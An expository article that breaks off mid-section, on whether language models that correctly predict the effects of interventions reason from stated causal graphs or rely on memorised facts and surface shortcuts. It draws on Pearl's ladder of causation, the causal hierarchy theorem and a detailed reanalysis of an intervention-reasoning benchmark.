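# Telling Causal Reasoning from Memorised Facts and Shortcuts When Language Models Predict the Effects of Interventions

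## What it means to predict an intervention, and three ways to get it right

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, including what will happen if someone acts. People now put causal questions to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. They ask whether a drug will help, what a price rise will do to sales, or which setting to change on a failing machine. The models often answer correctly, but since at least 2022 researchers have disagreed about how much a correct answer proves, because a model can reach one in different ways. It may work through the causal structure of the case, reproduce a fact from its training text, or use a surface cue in the question that gives the answer away. The difference matters most when nobody has tried the action yet, because then there is no recorded fact to reproduce.

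### Seeing and setting

Air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also drives the weather, so a low needle is a good reason to expect rain. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the weather doesn't change, and the needle is no longer evidence about the pressure. The psychologists Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) use this example in *Seeing Versus Doing* to distinguish two predictions that rest on the same causal knowledge: what to expect when we see a value, and what to expect when we set it.

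A causal graph represents such a case as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, so the barometer example becomes B ← A → C. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an SCM as having four parts: the background variables, the variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

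For the barometer, let every variable be 1 or 0, with A = 1 for low pressure, B = 1 for a low needle and C = 1 for rain. A simple SCM is then:

- A is 1 half the time.
- B equals A, except that noise flips it one time in ten.
- C equals A, except that separate noise flips it one time in ten.

An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a value from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes it do(X = x). In the SCM, do(B = 1) replaces the equation for B with "B = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, a perfect intervention removes every arrow into B and keeps every arrow out of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention need not involve human action, and any suitable outside process will do. For Waldmann and Hagmayer, a suitable process must control the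 variable completely, be independent of the other causes of the outcome, and affect the outcome only through that variable. Randomised trials try to meet these conditions by choosing at random who takes a drug.

An observer who sees the barometer needle low should put the chance of low pressure at 0.9, and so the chance of rain at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If someone sets the needle low instead, the chance of low pressure is still 0.5, so the chance of rain is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer.

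Suppose instead that the same three variables formed a chain, B → A → C, with the same error rates. Setting B would now affect C through A, and the chance of C would be 0.82 whether someone observed B = 1 or set it. Someone who only recorded the three variables would get the same frequencies from both systems. Setting B has different effects in the two systems only because one arrow points the other way.

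The effects of an intervention thus travel forward along the arrows, never backward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the gas level controls the flame and the flame cooks the meat. Overriding the flame changes how well done the meat is but does not change the gas level.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, the ladder of causation, and the barometer has a different answer on each:

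| Level | Question about the barometer | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The needle is low. Will it rain? | 0.82 |
| Doing | Someone has pushed the needle down. Will it rain? | 0.5 |
| Imagining | The needle was low and it rained. Would it have rained if someone had held the needle up? | 1 |

The last answer is certain because the imagined case keeps the same pressure and noise as the real one, and the needle affects neither. Intervention prediction means saying what will or will not change in a system after an intervention, and it belongs to the middle level.

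Mistaking one level for another can reverse a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented drug that physicians prescribe mainly to patients with a certain symptom, who also have a natural resistance to the disease. Among people who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone. The drug looks helpful because most of the people taking it have the resistance, but it harms people who lack that resistance.

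### The same test for people and for GPT-3

Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether people distinguish between seeing a value and setting it. In their second experiment, 48 students in Göttingen read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. All the students studied the same records of 20 animals, but each was randomly assigned one of two causal accounts. In one account, a single substance caused the other two, as in the barometer example; in the other, the three substances formed a causal chain. The students then imagined 20 new animals with a high level of one substance, which a doctor had either observed or produced, and estimated how many would have a high level of another.

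The records had the same error rates as the barometer example, so the ideal answer was about 16 animals in every condition except a doctor's intervention under the common-cause account, where it was 10. Students with that account gave an average of 14.79 for seeing and 9.04 for setting. Students with the chain account gave 13.67 and 14.04. None of them had watched an intervention, so they must have taken the difference from the causal account. But when the doctor lowered the substance instead of raising it, the common-cause group answered 6.29, although the right answer was 10.

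Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned this into a written test for GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI. They replaced the chimpanzees with wine casks, and the intervention was adding a substance by hand. GPT-3 predicted the effect of the intervention correctly under the common-cause account. But it gave the same predictions under the chain account, which requires different ones. It had evidently not used the sentences about structure, and Binz and Schulz judged its earlier success to be accidental.

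That result is now out of date. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four later models on graphs in which two causes share one effect. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the theory. They showed "explaining away", for instance, judging one cause less likely when the effect had occurred and the other cause was known to be present. These questions concern seeing a variable's value, not setting it, so they do not repeat the wine-cask test, and all four models are far weaker than those of late 2026. The older experiment's design is still useful, because Binz and Schulz would have recorded a success if they had run only the common-cause condition.

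### Three routes through one question

Suppose we tell a language model that smoking causes tar in the lungs, that tar causes cancer, and that there are no other causal relations. We then ask whether making a group of people smoke would change their rate of cancer.

The right answer is yes, and a model can reach it in three ways. It can infer the answer from the stated structure. The intervention cuts the arrows into smoking but leaves the path from smoking through tar to cancer intact, so changing smoking still affects cancer. The model can also rely on a memorised fact, which is a cause-and-effect statement it learned in training rather than from the question. Many documents link smoking to cancer, so a model that ignored the description would still say yes.

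The third way to get the right answer is to use a shortcut, a rule or surface cue that works on a test without the inference the test is meant to measure. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) are particularly concerned about relation retrieval, in which a model answers from the causal relations stated in a text and ignores the intervention. A cruder shortcut is to always answer "yes", which can do well on a test where most of the correct answers are "yes".

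Small changes to the question pull the routes apart:

| Question | Inference from the stated structure | Memorised fact | Relation retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking → tar → cancer. Someone makes people smoke. Does cancer change? | Yes (right) | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
| Smoking → tar → cancer. Someone holds tar at a fixed level. Does smoking still affect cancer? | No (right) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
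| Cancer → tar → smoking. Someone makes people smoke. Does cancer change? | No (right) | Yes (wrong) | No (right) |

A right answer to the opening question is almost no evidence of which route the model took. Fixing the tar exposes a model that relies on either memory or relation retrieval, because the intervention cuts the only path from smoking to cancer. Reversing the arrows exposes only a model that relies on memory. A model that answers no whenever a question sounds like a trick would pass both altered questions, so a tester also needs altered questions whose answer is yes.

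The correct answers in the table assume the stated structure. In real lungs, smoking might cause cancer by paths other than tar, so a well-informed reader might object to the second question. In a test of inference, the model is supposed to set such objections aside.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a different division, with two levels. At level 1 a model retrieves causal knowledge from its parameters or from the text it is given, and at level 2 it deduces causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to it. Level 1 therefore includes both memorised facts and relations the model reads in the text. Separating the two helps with diagnosis, because replacing "smoking" with an invented word prevents the model from using memorised facts about smoking but still lets it read the relations in the text.

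### Why accuracy cannot tell the routes apart

Suppose a model reasons correctly on 60% of the yes/no items in a test and guesses on the rest. It gets half of its guesses right, so it scores 60% + 20% = 80%. A model that does no causal inference would also score 80% if it recalled the answers to 60% of the items, or found a usable surface cue in 60% of them, and guessed on the rest. So would a model that reasoned correctly on 20% of the items, recalled the answers to 20%, found usable cues in 20% and guessed on the rest.

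If a model has a reliable way to get the answer on a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. A tester can use the score to estimate k, but not to identify how the model got its answers. A higher score doesn't help with this, because all of these models score 100% when k = 1.

A second score on altered items helps tell the two models apart. If the tester rewrites every item so that the remembered fact points to the wrong answer, the reasoning model still scores 80%. The recalling model misses the 60% of items it remembers, guesses half of the rest correctly, and falls to 20%. If the tester replaces the names with letters, the recalling model has nothing to recall and falls to 50%. These figures assume that each model uses only one method. A real model probably switches methods from one item to the next, so real drops will be smaller and harder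 to interpret.

Much of the field still reports a single score. In their September survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) find that evaluations often rely on the accuracy of the final answer, which makes it hard to say why a model failed, and that multiple-choice formats leave room for shortcuts. It is equally hard to say why a model succeeded. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue that early tests of everyday cause and effect confuse causal knowledge with causal reasoning. A model could score highly on such tests even if the "causal parrots" thesis were true, which holds that models repeat causal statements from their training text without being causal themselves.

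### A working definition

For the purpose of judging these tests, a model reasons causally about a question when its answer meets three conditions:

- It depends on the causal structure that the question states.
- It changes when someone changes a relevant part of that structure.
- It stays the same when someone changes only the wording.

Whether a change to the causal structure is relevant depends on the question. Turning the common cause into a chain should change the prediction for the wine casks, and GPT-3 failed that test. Adding an arrow from smoking to yellow fingers should not change the prediction about cancer. The wording condition covers new names, a new order of sentences and a new cover story. GPT-3 correctly answered several questions about which of four pills had killed a man, but when Binz and Schulz retold the problem with objects that switch a machine on and off, it got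 some answers wrong and gave contradictory explanations.

People and models can meet the conditions to different degrees. The Göttingen students were far off on some answers, but few people would conclude that they cannot reason about causes. A model may meet the conditions on graphs with three variables and fail on graphs with ten, so testers should report the range of structures they tried.

This definition covers only behaviour. A model that had learned a general procedure for following arrows would meet it, however that procedure worked internally. The definition also takes the causal structure as given, although in science the hard part is often finding the arrows or deciding which variables to consider at all. And it doesn't require the model to predict the size of an effect, which takes correct numbers as well as a correct graph. A corollary in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*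 (2025) states formally that if a model's estimates of how often things occur together differ from the real frequencies, its predictions about interventions are not guaranteed to be correct, even when its causal assumptions are true.

Outside of tests, hardly anyone states the causal graph. Zhao and colleagues use "intervention" more loosely, for any action introduced into a situation described in words. A physician who asks what a treatment will do for a particular patient supplies symptoms and a history, and relies on the model for the medical knowledge. Inference without medical facts would be of little use there. Language models hold many facts about causes and effects. Kasetty and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT models identified known cause-and-effect pairs with up to 96% accuracy.

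Chi and colleagues point out that deduction is not always better than recall, which is faster and well suited to simple cases. Someone who asks whether giving up smoking lowers the risk of cancer should get the established finding, which is better advice than an answer derived from a three-variable sketch. Recall is not enough when the action is new, or when the case differs from the recorded ones in a way that matters, as it would for a patient who lacks the resistance that made the invented drug look good.

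## What theory says about learning causation from text and proving it from answers

In 2018 Judea Pearl argued that a program learning only from observations could never predict the effect of an action that nobody had tried. An older argument in philosophy implies that no list of a program's answers could prove that it had reasoned, even if it had learned to make such predictions.

### Two systems that look alike until someone acts

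Pearl's argument depends on the difference between seeing and doing, and an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how large that difference can be. Let X = 1 mean that a patient took a treatment and Y = 1 that the patient recovered. Two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, stand for everything the patients' records leave out.

- In system 1, X equals U₁ and Y equals U₂, so the treatment has no effect.
- In system 2, X is 1 when the coins match. Y equals U₁, except that the treatment also cures patients whose coins are 0 and 1.

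| Coins U₁, U₂ | System 1: X, Y | System 2: X, Y | System 1, everyone treated: Y | System 2, everyone treated: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both systems, each combination of treatment and recovery occurs in a quarter of the records, so no one could tell the systems apart from the records, however many there were. But if a doctor treats everyone, half the patients recover in system 1 and three quarters in system 2. The difference comes from the patients in system 2 whose coins are 0 and 1. They never take the treatment unless someone intervenes, so the records don't show how it would affect them.

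Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. For almost every SCM, the facts at one level of the ladder of causation do not determine the facts at the next. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because every SCM has a rival that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), two of those colleagues, Ibeling and Icard, proved that the exceptions are also negligible under a different mathematical notion of size.

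The theorem applies only to people who have nothing but observations. People who can add assumptions can often work out the effect of an intervention from records, and much of causal inference consists of methods for doing so. In the example, a doctor who knew that no hidden factor influenced both treatment and recovery could rule out system 2, where the first coin influences both.

### Pearl's argument and the trouble with text

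Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, applied this reasoning to the learning systems of the time, which improved by adjusting their parameters to fit a stream of observations. Pearl argued that a system that used only properties of the observed data would remain on the first level, regardless of its training goal or how much data it had. For example, it could not learn from sales figures what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers would react to the new price and the old figures do not include that reaction.

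This holds for a system that has only the patients' records, but a language model's training text also describes what happened when people intervened. It might include, for example, the sentence "When doctors gave the treatment to patients chosen at random, three quarters recovered." That sentence gives the recovery rate to expect from giving patients the treatment, which even unlimited records would leave undetermined.

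Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, distinguish passive data from observational data. A language model receives its text passively, since it does not choose or perform any of the actions described, but the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone reads about them later. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, likewise accept the hierarchy but reject the conclusion Pearl drew from it, and they tested their view on a transformer trained on text about 59,049 SCMs. They point out that even *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* describes interventions, as when Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then considers what she could do if eating a cake made her larger or smaller.

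Pearl largely conceded this. He told the science writer Dana Mackenzie, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" when the data is text, because text can contain information from the higher levels. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a captain's signal would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, it explained correctly that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough to kill him. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He predicted that anyone who gave it a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation, would have to coach it again from the start. The theorem has no bearing on this prediction about behaviour, but testers can check it for each new model.

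### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, noticed the same gap in the argument against language models, but thought the models gained little of value from it. One of their examples is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist can establish this from measurements, and anyone else can read it in an encyclopaedia. Language models learn it the second way. Zečević and colleagues think this lacks what we normally mean by understanding.

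They call one SCM, M₂, a "meta SCM" with respect to another, M₁, if observations of M₂ alone are enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. Here M₁ is the atmosphere and M₂ is the process by which people come to write about it. A language model is trained only on the writing, and it learns which causal statements tend to go with which questions. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the relevant fact was in its training data and was also the best answer by the standard used in training.

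They did not prove the conjecture. A proof would have to identify the process that produced the causal statements in the training data and show that those statements were the best answers by the training standard, and they consider both steps infeasible or nearly so. They tested only whether models gave correct answers, which both the conjecture and its rivals predict.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the conjecture. They asked six questions about causal chains made of invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six, which a model guessing between yes and no would do one time in 64. Because the things were invented, GPT-4 could not have recited the answers from text it had read. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had read the general principle that causes can be linked in chains, but applying that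 principle to unfamiliar things takes more than repeating text.

Both sides agree that models can learn causal information from text, but they disagree about whether this includes general methods or only facts. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a model can learn a method. They trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert who first intervened on each of five variables, then used the results to push one of them as high as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the recordings, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test. The agent discovered this by experimenting and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

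The same researchers gave written puzzles to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered. After seeing four worked examples in which only two of these properties ever mattered, it solved cases in which the third did, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

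These results refute the general claim that passive training can teach only facts. They are weaker evidence about what a language model learns from ordinary web pages, because the agent learned from recordings of an expert who experimented systematically, and the graphs were small. The agent and Chinchilla could also experiment before committing to a choice, whereas a model answering a written question about an intervention usually has only the description.

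### A machine that looks up its answers

A model might answer every question in a causal test correctly without reasoning about causes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up each reply in a store its makers had filled in advance. Block thought it obvious that such a machine is not intelligent. The doctrine he called psychologism holds that intelligence depends on how a system processes information, so two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

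A machine that looks up stored answers is easy to build for a fixed test. A benchmark with 1,000 yes/no questions needs only 1,000 stored answers, and a model may accidentally memorise them if the benchmark is online. A common objection to Block's example is that a table for open conversation would be impossibly large.

Causal questions fall somewhere in between. Three variables can form 25 causal graphs. Each graph has six ordered pairs of variables, so a table that answers "If someone changes this variable, does that one change?" for every graph needs only 150 entries. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and the table would need almost 4 × 10²⁰ entries.

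A tester who draws questions at random from the larger set can therefore rule out a partial table of stored answers. A model that had stored half the answers and guessed the rest would be right 75% of the time, and would have about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of getting 100 questions in a row right. A complete table would pass, but no computer could hold one. Random questions are much less effective at ruling out a short rule that happens to give the right answers, because a rule takes up very little space however many questions it covers.

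A definition of causal reasoning based only on behaviour would count the complete table as a reasoner, and anyone who agrees with Block will see that as a fault in the definition. The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

### What good decisions reveal

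Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. The barometer system shows how their proof works. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 0.4. Someone announces that, with probability q, an outside process will stop any rain; otherwise, a person will push the barometer's needle down.

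If the needle has no effect on rain, the chance of rain is (1 − q) × 0.5, and a good decision-maker leaves the umbrella at home once q exceeds 0.2. If instead the needle affected pressure and pressure affected rain, the chance would be (1 − q) × 0.82, and the decision-maker would leave the umbrella at home once q exceeded about 0.51. Someone who sees only whether the decision-maker carries an umbrella can find the value of q at which the decision changes and use it to calculate how the needle affects rain. The proof applies the same method to many mixtures of interventions.

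The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent makes a single decision that does not affect what determines its payoff, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, meaning changes to a variable that do not depend on the values of the others.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.

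For almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its payoff. If the agent's payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links. Another theorem proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions.

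Richens and Everitt's result does not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent's decisions under interventions are already information from the second level. They conclude that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. This does not answer Block, because a table that listed the best decision for every possible intervention would also be informationally equivalent to one. The result leaves open how the agent uses the information it has.

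Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covered tasks in which the agent's actions do change its surroundings. They assume a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error has a limit:

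|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate could be off by up to 0.24 when n is 11 and up to about 0.07 when n is 101. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything.

Richens and colleagues also proved, however, that an observer can't work out anything useful about the size of any of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if those choices are perfect. For example, an agent that wants to reach a certain state in one step will choose action a over action b whether their chances of success are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1.

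A benchmark of yes/no questions does not meet the conditions of either theorem. The 2024 proof works by finding the exact point at which a decision changes, but the answer to "Does the cancer rate change?" is "yes" whether the effect is large or tiny. Both theorems also assume good performance across the whole range of interventions or goals, and a model with 95% average accuracy may fail on every question of one kind. Most importantly, the theorems are about an agent that has learned one environment, whereas a benchmark typically describes a new system in each question and tests whether the model can use the description.

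The theorems still suggest how to make a test more informative. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes to reveal part of a causal model. A tester could therefore ask about many interventions on the same system, and ask whether each one has an effect and how large it is.

### Is deleting arrows a form of reasoning?

Suppose a model passes a large random test because it has learned to delete the arrows into the variable that someone sets, then look for a path of arrows from the supposed cause to the effect. People disagree about whether following this rule is causal reasoning or a shortcut.

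Those who call it reasoning can point out that the rule follows directly from the definition of a perfect intervention. Pearl praised the mathematics of causation for turning causal analysis into "a mathematical game", comparable to algebra or school geometry. A student who applied the rule correctly to an unfamiliar graph would get full marks. The rule also works on systems that nobody has described, where memory or a stored table would not help.

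Those who call it a shortcut can point out that people also follow procedures they do not understand. Zečević and colleagues mention children who carry out the steps of a calculation without grasping why they give the right answer. They had the same worry about GPT-3, whose accuracy on 20 questions about causal chains rose from 45% to 100% when they put worked examples in the prompt. They could not tell whether it had understood the task or was copying the pattern. Luminous, a model from Aleph Alpha, rose from 50% to 75%, but answering "yes" every time would also score 75%. Zečević and colleagues think that only a test without worked examples can reveal real understanding.

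A stronger argument on this side is that the rule is correct only for perfect interventions. Suppose someone rewires the barometer so that the needle points low whenever it would have pointed high, and vice versa. Richens and Everitt count this kind of reversal as an intervention, but the needle still depends on the pressure. A low needle is now a sign of high pressure, and the chance of rain given a low needle is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A model that deleted the arrow whenever the text said someone had interfered with the needle would answer 0.5.

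Whether the rule is a shortcut therefore depends on what triggers it. For perfect interventions on a stated graph, the rule is exactly the inference the test is meant to measure, so it makes little sense to call it a shortcut there. It is a shortcut if a word such as "sets" or "changes" triggers it regardless of what the action does to the system. A tester can check this by describing both barometers in similar words, the one with the needle pushed down by hand and the one with the reversed needle. A model that deletes the arrow in the first case and keeps it in the second is responding to the intervention itself. Even if the model has only learned a longer rule, a rule that gave the right answer for every kind of intervention would amount to the formal theory of causation.

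## A benchmark built to isolate intervention reasoning

Deleting arrows from a stated graph is a simple enough step to test by itself, without calculation or specialist knowledge. Kasetty and colleagues built such a test in 2024. They describe a graph of two or three variables, say that someone has set one of the variables, and ask a yes-or-no question about whether one variable affects another. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 from Meta, all now more than two years old and far weaker than the models of late 2026.

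The two versions of the work, released in April and December 2024, reach different conclusions about whether memorised facts affected the answers.

### The intervention effect

Let C(G) be 1 if a path of arrows leads from one chosen variable to another in graph G, and 0 if none does. A model has to predict how an intervention changes C, a quantity called the intervention effect:

IE = C(G) − C(G after do)

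An IE of 1 means the intervention removed the causal relation, and an IE of 0 means it made no difference. The IE can't be −1, because deleting arrows never creates a path. In the smoking example, holding tar fixed has an IE of 1 for the relation between smoking and cancer, and 0 for the relation between tar and cancer.

The benchmark uses three graphs. One has a single arrow, A → B. The confounding graph, B ← A → C, has the same shape as the barometer example, with A as the common cause. The mediation graph, A → B → C, is a chain in which A affects C only through B. Setting each variable in turn and asking about each relation gives 22 items:

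| Graph | Variable set | Relations with IE = 1 | Relations with IE = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables: A → B | A | none | A to B, B to A |
| | B | A to B | B to A |
| Confounding: B ← A → C | A | none | A to B, A to C, B to C |
| | B | A to B | A to C, B to C |
| | C | A to C | A to B, B to C |
| Mediation: A → B → C | A | none | A to B, A to C, B to C |
| | B | A to B, A to C | B to C |
| | C | A to C, B to C | A to B |

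Seven items have an IE of 1 and 15 have an IE of 0. In ten of those 15, the relation exists before the intervention and remains after it. In the other five, it never existed, as with B to C in the confounding graph.

Two of the items form a matched pair. In both three-variable graphs, a tester can set B and ask whether A affects C. The right answer is yes in the confounding graph, where A has a direct arrow to C, and no in the mediation graph, where the only path runs through B. Since the intervention and question are the same, a model that gets both right must be using the description of the graph. The two wine-cask accounts that GPT-3 could not tell apart in 2022 were the same kind of pair.

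### The prompt and the score

Each prompt first names the variables and lists the arrows in the form "[A] causes [B]", adding that these are all the causal relationships in the graph. It then states that someone performs a perfect intervention, written in Pearl's do notation. Finally, it asks whether one variable causes a change in another in the graph after the intervention. The prompt doesn't describe that new graph, so the model has to work it out. The prompts include no worked examples.

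The phrase "perfect intervention" is textbook language that indicates which formal rule applies. A question about a price rise or a new drug would not include that cue, so the model would have to recognise that the question concerns an intervention. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the model can recognise when to apply it.

Kasetty and colleagues also ask each question without the intervention, to check whether the model has read the original graph correctly. A model earns a point only if it gets the original relation and the IE right. Since the IE is the difference between the answers with and without the intervention, both answers must be right.

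A model that always said "yes" would report no change on any item, and so would predict the IE correctly on 15 of the 22. With the extra requirement, it would get only the ten items where the relation exists and still holds after the intervention. A model that always said "no" would get five. Flipping a coin for each answer would score 25% on average, compared with 50% on an ordinary yes/no test.

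### What simple rules would score

The stricter score does not stop every shortcut. The table of correct answers is short enough to work out by hand what various rules would earn:

| Rule | Items right, out of 22 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer no | 5 | 23% |
| Always answer yes | 10 | 45% |
| Read the graph, but answer no after any intervention | 12 | 55% |
| Read the graph and ignore the intervention | 15 | 68% |
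| Read the graph, and treat a relation as gone only if someone set its effect | 21 | 95% |
| Delete the arrows into the variable that someone set, then look for a path | 22 | 100% |

A model that ignores the intervention is doing relation retrieval, which works on every item with an IE of 0. A model could therefore score 68% overall without using the intervention at all.

The endpoint rule, which scores 21, is more troubling. For whether A affects C after someone sets a variable, the rule gives "no" if that variable is C and the original graph's answer otherwise. It never traces how an intervention in the middle of a path affects what comes later. It fails only on whether A affects C in the mediation graph after someone sets B, because that intervention cuts a path without setting C.

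Another rule gets all 22 items right without being correct in general. Under this rule, a causal relation disappears if an intervention sets the effect or any variable on a path between cause and effect. Kasetty and colleagues use almost the same words to explain when IE equals 1, and the description is accurate for their three graphs because no two variables are connected by more than one path. But suppose A affects C both directly and through B. Setting B would leave the direct arrow in place, so A would still affect C, but the rule would count the relation as gone. A perfect score on this benchmark therefore can't show whether a model checks for other paths.

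### Results with meaningless names

For the main test, the variables had random strings of letters as names, so memorised facts could not help. The researchers drew 15 sets of names for each item. The table compares four of the models with two of the simple rules. The bottom row is an average over the 22 items, calculated from the published scores:

| Graph | Variable set | Ignoring the intervention | Endpoint rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
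|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Confounding | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | C | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| | B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
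| | C | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| All 22 items | | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

GPT-4-turbo did best, with scores from 0.93 to 1.0. LLaMA-2 averaged 0.51 and LLaMA-3 0.59. Some of LLaMA-2's failures were errors about the original relations, not about the effects of interventions. In the version that Kasetty and colleagues released in April, it identified only 63% of the original relations correctly in the confounding graph, and each such error loses the point under the scoring rule.

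The average scores alone would be misleading, and the results on individual items give a much clearer picture. GPT-4's 0.94 and GPT-4o's 0.96 are about what the endpoint rule would score, and GPT-3.5 would have scored higher by ignoring the interventions.

To check for relation retrieval, Kasetty and colleagues compared items with an IE of 0 and items with an IE of 1. A model that ignored the intervention would get every item with an IE of 0 right and every item with an IE of 1 wrong. On the seven items where the relation disappears, GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.98, GPT-4o 0.96 and GPT-4 0.92. Pure relation retrieval can't explain those scores, and occasional retrieval could account for only a few percent of the answers.

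Scores dropped significantly from IE = 0 to IE = 1 in only two cases. GPT-3.5 fell from 0.47 to 0.20 in the confounding graph for interventions on C, and LLaMA-3 fell from 1.0 to 0.67 in the two-variable graph.

GPT-3.5's other errors were the opposite: it reacted too much to the intervention. It read at least 99% of the original relations correctly, but scored only 0.58 in the mediation graph on interventions that set A, which should not change any relation. It must often have treated a relation as removed when it was still there. GPT-4 made the same mistake less often, scoring 0.78. A tester who checked only whether models ignore the intervention would miss this kind of error.

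The endpoint rule needs a different check. Kasetty and colleagues did not discuss the rule, but they report separate scores for the one item on which it fails. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o got that item right with all 15 sets of names, GPT-4 with 12 and GPT-3.5 with six. The rule would have scored zero, so neither GPT-4-turbo nor GPT-4o can have been following it.

The matched pair supports the same conclusion for GPT-4-turbo. In the mediation graph, it always answered correctly that setting B stops A from affecting C. In the confounding graph, where A should still affect C, the published score of 0.96 is an average of this item and one other, so GPT-4-turbo scored at least 0.92 on this item. It gave different answers to the same question about the same intervention, and the only relevant difference was the graph.

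By the behavioural definition used here, that is good evidence of inference from the stated structure, though it covers a very small range of structures. The evidence against the endpoint rule comes from one of the 22 items, and the 15 sets of names change only its wording. The benchmark has no graph on which deleting arrows properly and using the rule about variables on a path would give different answers.

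### Replacing the word "intervention"

A model might have learned from textbooks that the word "intervention" or the do notation usually precedes a certain kind of answer. To test this, Kasetty and colleagues explained interventions to the models but called them by a random string of characters. They then asked the usual questions with that string in place of "intervention".

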